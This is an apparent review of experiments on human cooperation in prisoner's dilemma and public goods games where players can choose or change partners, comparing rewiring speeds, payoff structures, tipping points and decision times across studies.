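People cooperate more when they can choose their partners, but groups rarely settle at full cooperation or full defection. In most experiments, cooperation either stays at an intermediate level or comes close to 100 per cent and then collapses as the game ends.

Fixed networks do little for cooperation. In *Cooperation and Contagion in Web-Based, Networked Public Goods Experiments*, Suri and Watts (2011) had groups of 24 play a public goods game with their neighbours. Changing the network from separate cliques to a random pattern had no significant effect on contributions. In *Consistent Strategy Updating in Spatial and Non-Spatial Behavioral Experiments*, Grujić, Röhl and colleagues (2012) analysed the choices of 400 people on square lattices and found cooperation well below what models predict. Letting people move may not help either.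 In *Short-Range Mobility and the Evolution of Cooperation*, Antonioni, Tomassini and Sánchez (2015) let people move on a grid. Clusters of cooperators formed but dissolved within a few rounds, because the cooperators at their edges stopped tolerating defectors.

### Slow and fast partner changes

*Dynamic Social Networks Promote Cooperation in Experiments with Humans* (Rand, Arbesman and Christakis, 2011) compares groups whose ties changed at different speeds. *Contagion of Cooperation in Static and Fluid Social Networks* (Jordan, Rand and colleagues, 2013) describes the design and reanalyses the data. Groups were recruited online, averaged 20 people and began with a fifth of all possible ties. In each round, a player either paid 50 points per partner to give each partner 100, or gave nothing to anyone. Every round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last, so a game lasted five rounds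 on average.

In some groups the network stayed fixed, and in others the program reshuffled it every round. In the rest, the program picked 10 or 30 per cent of all pairs after each round and showed one player in each pair what the other had just done. That player could then make or break the tie without the other's consent. The extreme popularity model has almost the same tie rule and the same payoffs.

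Cooperation declined in the fixed, reshuffled and 10 per cent groups. It held steady in the 30 per cent groups, but far below full cooperation. Judging by the number of decisions that Jordan and colleagues analysed, players cooperated about 48 per cent of the time on fixed networks, 55 per cent when 10 per cent of pairs could change, and 62 per cent when 30 per cent could.

Players also chose to change their ties less often as the game went on. In the 30 per cent groups, they mostly added ties at first, but from about round 5 they usually left ties as they were. A longer game might therefore have turned out differently.

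### Nearly full cooperation

Wang, Suri and Watts (2012), in *Cooperation and assortativity with dynamic partner updating*, let players choose which partners to add or drop. Groups of 24 played 12 rounds with R = 4, S = −1, T = 7 and P = 1, and everyone started with five partners. After every r rounds, each player could make up to k changes, where r was 1, 3 or 6 and k was 1, 3 or 5. Players could drop a partner unilaterally, but adding one required the other player's consent. Everyone could see what all the others had done in the previous five rounds.

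When players could change partners every round or every third round, cooperation stayed between 80 and 100 per cent for most of the game. In the last rounds it fell as low as on fixed networks. Cooperation was also higher than on fixed networks from the start, before anyone could have gained or lost a partner. Copying cannot explain this early difference. Players probably expected that defecting would lose them partners. Many had played before, since 108 people filled the 2,256 places in the 94 games, an average of about 21 games each.

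Cooperators rarely dropped defectors. Only 10 per cent of all changes to ties were cuts, and when players could make changes every round, cooperators accepted about 40 per cent of defectors' proposals. With these payoffs, adding a cooperating partner gains 4 points per round, while dropping a defector avoids a loss of only 1. When players could make three or five changes per round, nearly every pair of players was linked by round 4. If a few players defected later, cooperators responded by defecting too, and defection spread through the whole group.

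Wang and colleagues then lowered S to −5 and P to −1. This reduced S − P from −2 to −4, which would make cooperating less attractive in a well-mixed population. But a cooperator now saved 5 points by dropping a defector, more than a new cooperating partner would bring. Cuts rose to 22 per cent of changes, and in seven of nine groups cooperation was above 90 per cent in nine of the 12 rounds. This is the strongest evidence that human groups can come close to full cooperation.

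In the active linking model, the changed payoffs would not affect whether full cooperation is stable, because R and T stayed the same. Full cooperation is stable if mixed ties are less than R/T (here 4/7) times as common as ties between cooperators. The model assumes that ties break at fixed rates, but these players broke ties more readily when defecting partners reduced their payoffs more.

### A cooperative core and a defecting edge

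*Core-Periphery Segregation in Evolving Prisoner's Dilemma Networks*, by Sohn, Choi and Ahn, covers four sessions at Korea University with 35 to 40 people each. The players knew the game would last 20 rounds. In each round they could propose to play with up to 20 others, and two people played only if both had proposed. They could cooperate with one partner and defect against another. Two players who cooperated with each other got 75 points each, two who defected got 25 each, and a cooperator got nothing from a defector.

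Each extra partner cost more than the last. A player with k partners paid 4.4(k − 1)² points in the low-cost sessions and 8.8(k − 1)² in the high-cost ones. If everyone cooperated, the best number of partners was ten at the low cost and five at the high cost. The table shows the share of choices that were cooperative.

| Session | Round 1 | Round 10 | Highest | Round 19 | Round 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
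| Low cost, first | 50% | 59% | 73% | 63% | 26% |
| Low cost, second | 45% | 66% | 76% | 61% | 11% |
| High cost, first | 53% | 79% | 88% | 70% | 25% |
| High cost, second | 67% | 86% | 87% | 56% | 22% |

Cooperation rose in every session but never became universal. Pairs in which both players had cooperated stayed together 96 per cent of the time, compared with 21 per cent of mixed pairs and 14 per cent of pairs of defectors. At these rates, a tie between cooperators lasts about 19 times as long as a mixed tie, more than double the ratio in the main example of active linking. Cooperators formed a dense core, while defectors at the edge moved from partner to partner.

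Defectors earned more in the early rounds and cooperators earned more later. Many early defectors later tried to cooperate but could not join the core, because its members were already committed to one another. The rising cost of each partner probably made the core harder to enter. If players had simply copied higher earners and been able to gain partners freely, the defectors should have disappeared once cooperators earned more.

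### Paying to change partners

*Costly partner switching in human social networks reduces linking* (Bednarik, Fehl and Semmann, 2013) tested whether cooperation survives when new partners are expensive. Ten players started with three partners each and chose separately whether to cooperate with each one. The game lasted 30 rounds, although the players did not know this. Two cooperators earned €0.25 each, and two defectors earned nothing. When only one player cooperated, the defector earned €0.40 and the cooperator lost €0.10.

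One treatment had a fixed network. In the other three, players could leave a partner and receive a new one, and each new tie was free, cost €0.10 or cost €0.50, depending on the treatment. Cooperation was significantly higher in all three than on the fixed network. Players broke by far the most ties when new ones were free and the fewest when a new tie cost €0.50, which was as much as a player earned from two rounds of mutual cooperation.

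Cooperation therefore stayed high even when players rarely left their partners. The possibility of losing a partner may be enough to keep people cooperating, whereas in models where players don't look ahead, partner choice affects cooperation only when ties change.

Players broke a tie after mutual cooperation only 0.05 per cent of the time. Bednarik and colleagues conclude that people experiment at random almost 1,000 times less often than expected. But this figure measures only how rarely players left a cooperative partner, and they could still have experimented by defecting and keeping the tie.

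### A threshold or a best speed

Rand and colleagues found that cooperation failed when 10 per cent of pairs could change per round but lasted when 30 per cent could, which looks like a threshold. Wang and colleagues found no threshold. Even one change per player every three rounds raised cooperation significantly, and further increases in the rate of change added progressively less.

Shirado, Fu and colleagues (2013), in *Quality versus quantity of social ties in experimental cooperative networks*, found instead that cooperation held up best at an intermediate rate of change in ties. They tested nine rates, allowing from 0 to 100 per cent of pairs to change their ties each round, with ten groups at each rate and an average of 17 people per group. The payoffs and the rule for changing ties matched those of the earlier 10 and 30 per cent groups, but every game lasted 15 rounds and ended without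 warning. Cooperation started at about 65 per cent. It stayed fairly steady when 70 per cent of pairs could change per round but visibly declined at 0, 30 and 100 per cent.

The two experiments gave different results at 30 per cent. Game length is one likely reason, since games in the earlier experiment lasted five rounds on average.

Shirado and colleagues explain the best speed by how cooperators try to leave defectors while defectors try to reach cooperators. When ties change slowly, players want more partners and accept defectors. At 100 per cent, defectors make new ties with cooperators so quickly that cooperators cannot keep up, and some give up and defect. In Fu, Wu and Wang's model, very fast changes instead cut defectors off from the cooperators they might have copied. The experiment therefore supports the model's prediction of a best speed but not its explanation.

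The table puts the experiments on a common scale. Each of Wang and colleagues' groups had 24 players, who formed 276 pairs, so one change per player per round could affect at most 9 per cent of them.

| Experiment | Pairs that could change per round | Who decides on a new tie | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rand and colleagues | 0, 10 or 30% | One player | Steady only at 30% |
| Wang and colleagues, original payoffs | 0 to 43% | Both players | Rises with speed, but less and less |
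| Wang and colleagues, changed payoffs | 0, 9, 43 or 200% | Both players | Large rise by 9%, no appreciable gain after 43% |
| Shirado and colleagues | 0 to 100% | One player | Best at 70% |

A value of 200 per cent means that both players in every pair could make a change each round. The scale is only rough, because choosing a particular partner is more useful than being allowed to decide about a random one.

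With the original payoffs, Wang and colleagues tested only rates below 70 per cent, so their results do not rule out a peak there. With the changed payoffs, cooperation was no lower at 200 per cent than at 43 per cent. But in that experiment a defector could not force a new tie on a cooperator, so the proposed reason for a decline at high speeds did not apply. Shirado and colleagues expect that requiring mutual consent would probably have changed their own results.

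Bara and colleagues argue that Wang and colleagues missed a threshold because they tested too narrow a range of speeds. This criticism is weak for the threshold suggested by the 10 and 30 per cent groups, because one change every three rounds affects at most 3 per cent of pairs per round and already had a clear effect. There could be a threshold at even lower speeds, but a 12-round game is too short to find it, since players had only one chance to change partners when r = 6.

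Timing may also matter. In groups that began as separate cliques, one change after each of rounds 3, 6 and 9 raised cooperation significantly, but three changes after round 6 did not.

Little independent evidence supports a best speed. *Intermediate Levels of Network Fluidity Amplify Economic Growth and Mitigate Economic Inequality*, by Nishi, Shirado and Christakis, reports data from 90 networks and 1,529 people. Shirado and colleagues' experiment has the same numbers, so the data are probably the same. Later experiments often add features instead of testing more speeds. For example, *Punishment is slower than cooperation or defection in online network games* describes 15-round games from 2018 and 2023 in which players could also punish one another.

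### Looking for a tipping point

The experiments offer little direct evidence for or against a tipping point, partly because most of the published results are averages over groups. The four sessions in Korea are an exception. The session that started with the least cooperation, 45 per cent, later peaked at 76 per cent. Another started at 50 per cent, fell to 37 per cent in round 4, and then recovered to a peak of 73 per cent. If these groups had a tipping point, it was probably below 37 per cent.

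Shirado and colleagues had many more groups but kept only those in which 40 to 85 per cent of players cooperated at the start. This made the speeds easier to compare, but it removed the groups most likely to have started below a tipping point.

Their data also show how players responded to their neighbours. If a share m of a player's neighbours cooperated, the estimated chance of switching in the next round was

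1 / [1 + exp(4.94m − 2.06)] for a cooperator and

1 / [1 + exp(2.15 − 2.50m)] for a defector.

A cooperator therefore had a 50 per cent chance of switching when 41.7 per cent of their neighbours cooperated, and a defector had the same chance when 86 per cent did. According to these formulas, about 10 per cent of defectors start cooperating even if none of their neighbours cooperates, and about 5 per cent of cooperators defect even if all their neighbours cooperate. So neither full cooperation nor full defection is stable or absorbing. In a group of 17 cooperators, the chance that all would cooperate again in the next round is only 39 per cent.

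If these formulas applied to a large population in which everyone's neighbours were typical of the whole, the population would have only one stable state, a mixture with about 16 per cent cooperators. But at 80 per cent, the share of cooperators would fall by only about 1.2 percentage points per round. A population that started at 65 per cent would be close to 16 per cent by round 15, while one that started at 80 per cent would still have 51 per cent cooperators. Someone observing only 15 rounds could easily mistake this for bistability. The calculation leaves out partner choice and differences among people, so it does not predict what the actual groups would do.

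Even a strong link between early and late cooperation would not prove that a tipping point exists. Wang and colleagues note that chance differences in initial cooperation often persist for many rounds. *Prosocial Orientation Alters Network Dynamics and Fosters Cooperation* suggests that people who care more about others attract and keep more cooperative partners, so a group with many such people could also start and finish with high cooperation without a tipping point.

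Artificial players could provide a better test. Suri and Watts included artificial players in their fixed networks that always contributed everything or always contributed nothing. Researchers could do the same in groups where people choose their partners, then remove the artificial players and see whether their effect lasts.

### What people respond to

In most of the models, players copy others who earn more. Players in the experiments of Rand and colleagues and Shirado and colleagues could not easily do this, because they saw their neighbours' choices but not their neighbours' earnings.

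*Decision time is associated with future cooperation and social rewiring decisions* (Zhu, 2026) reanalysed an experiment in which some players could see their neighbours' wealth. Eighty groups of about 17 people played ten rounds, and after each round 30 per cent of pairs could change their tie. Making wealth visible reduced cooperation, whether or not players started with equal wealth. People may have copied rich defectors, which could explain this, but seeing others' wealth could also have discouraged cooperation in other ways.

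When players could not see others' earnings, they still responded to what their neighbours did, and defection spread more easily than cooperation. Jordan and colleagues' estimates imply that the odds of a cooperator switching to defection are about 15 times as high if all neighbours defect as if all cooperate. The odds of a defector switching to cooperation are only about 3.5 times as high if all neighbours cooperate as if all defect.

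In the early rounds of the 30 per cent groups, however, whether defectors started cooperating did not depend significantly on their neighbours' behaviour. Jordan and colleagues think these defectors wanted to attract new partners. The Harvard Crimson (2011) reported that defectors in this experiment were twice as eager to cooperate after being excluded. People who look ahead in this way, unlike imitators, could escape from full defection.

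Players may also use reputations to choose partners. *Cooperation, clustering, and assortative mixing in dynamic networks*, by David Melamed and colleagues, tested this with 2,675 people by varying what they knew about others' past behaviour. Reputation affected whom people chose, but the level of cooperation depended only on whether ties could change. According to Northwestern University's summary of the study, fixed networks produced just as much cooperation as changing ones if players could treat each partner differently. Players in Bednarik and colleagues' fixed network could also do this, but they cooperated less than those in the changing networks. So it is unclear whether rewarding and punishing individual partners can replace the option to leave them.

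Copying also explains little of the collapse at the end of some games. In every session in Korea, cooperation fell by more than half between rounds 19 and 20. Players knew that nobody could respond to what they did in the last round, so the low final figures are not evidence that full defection is a stable end state. Not telling players which round is last avoids this problem, but 15 or 30 rounds may still be too few for a group to reach a stable state.

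How long people take to decide may indicate whether they are about to change strategy. Zhu found that when a defector took about 2.7 times as long to decide, the odds that they would cooperate in the next round were 44 per cent higher. When a cooperator took 2.7 times as long, the odds that they would keep cooperating were 24 per cent lower. Two groups with the same level of cooperation could therefore differ in how likely they are to change. Zhu's analysis predicts individual decisions, and no one has yet tested whether hesitation can warn of a collapse in a whole group.
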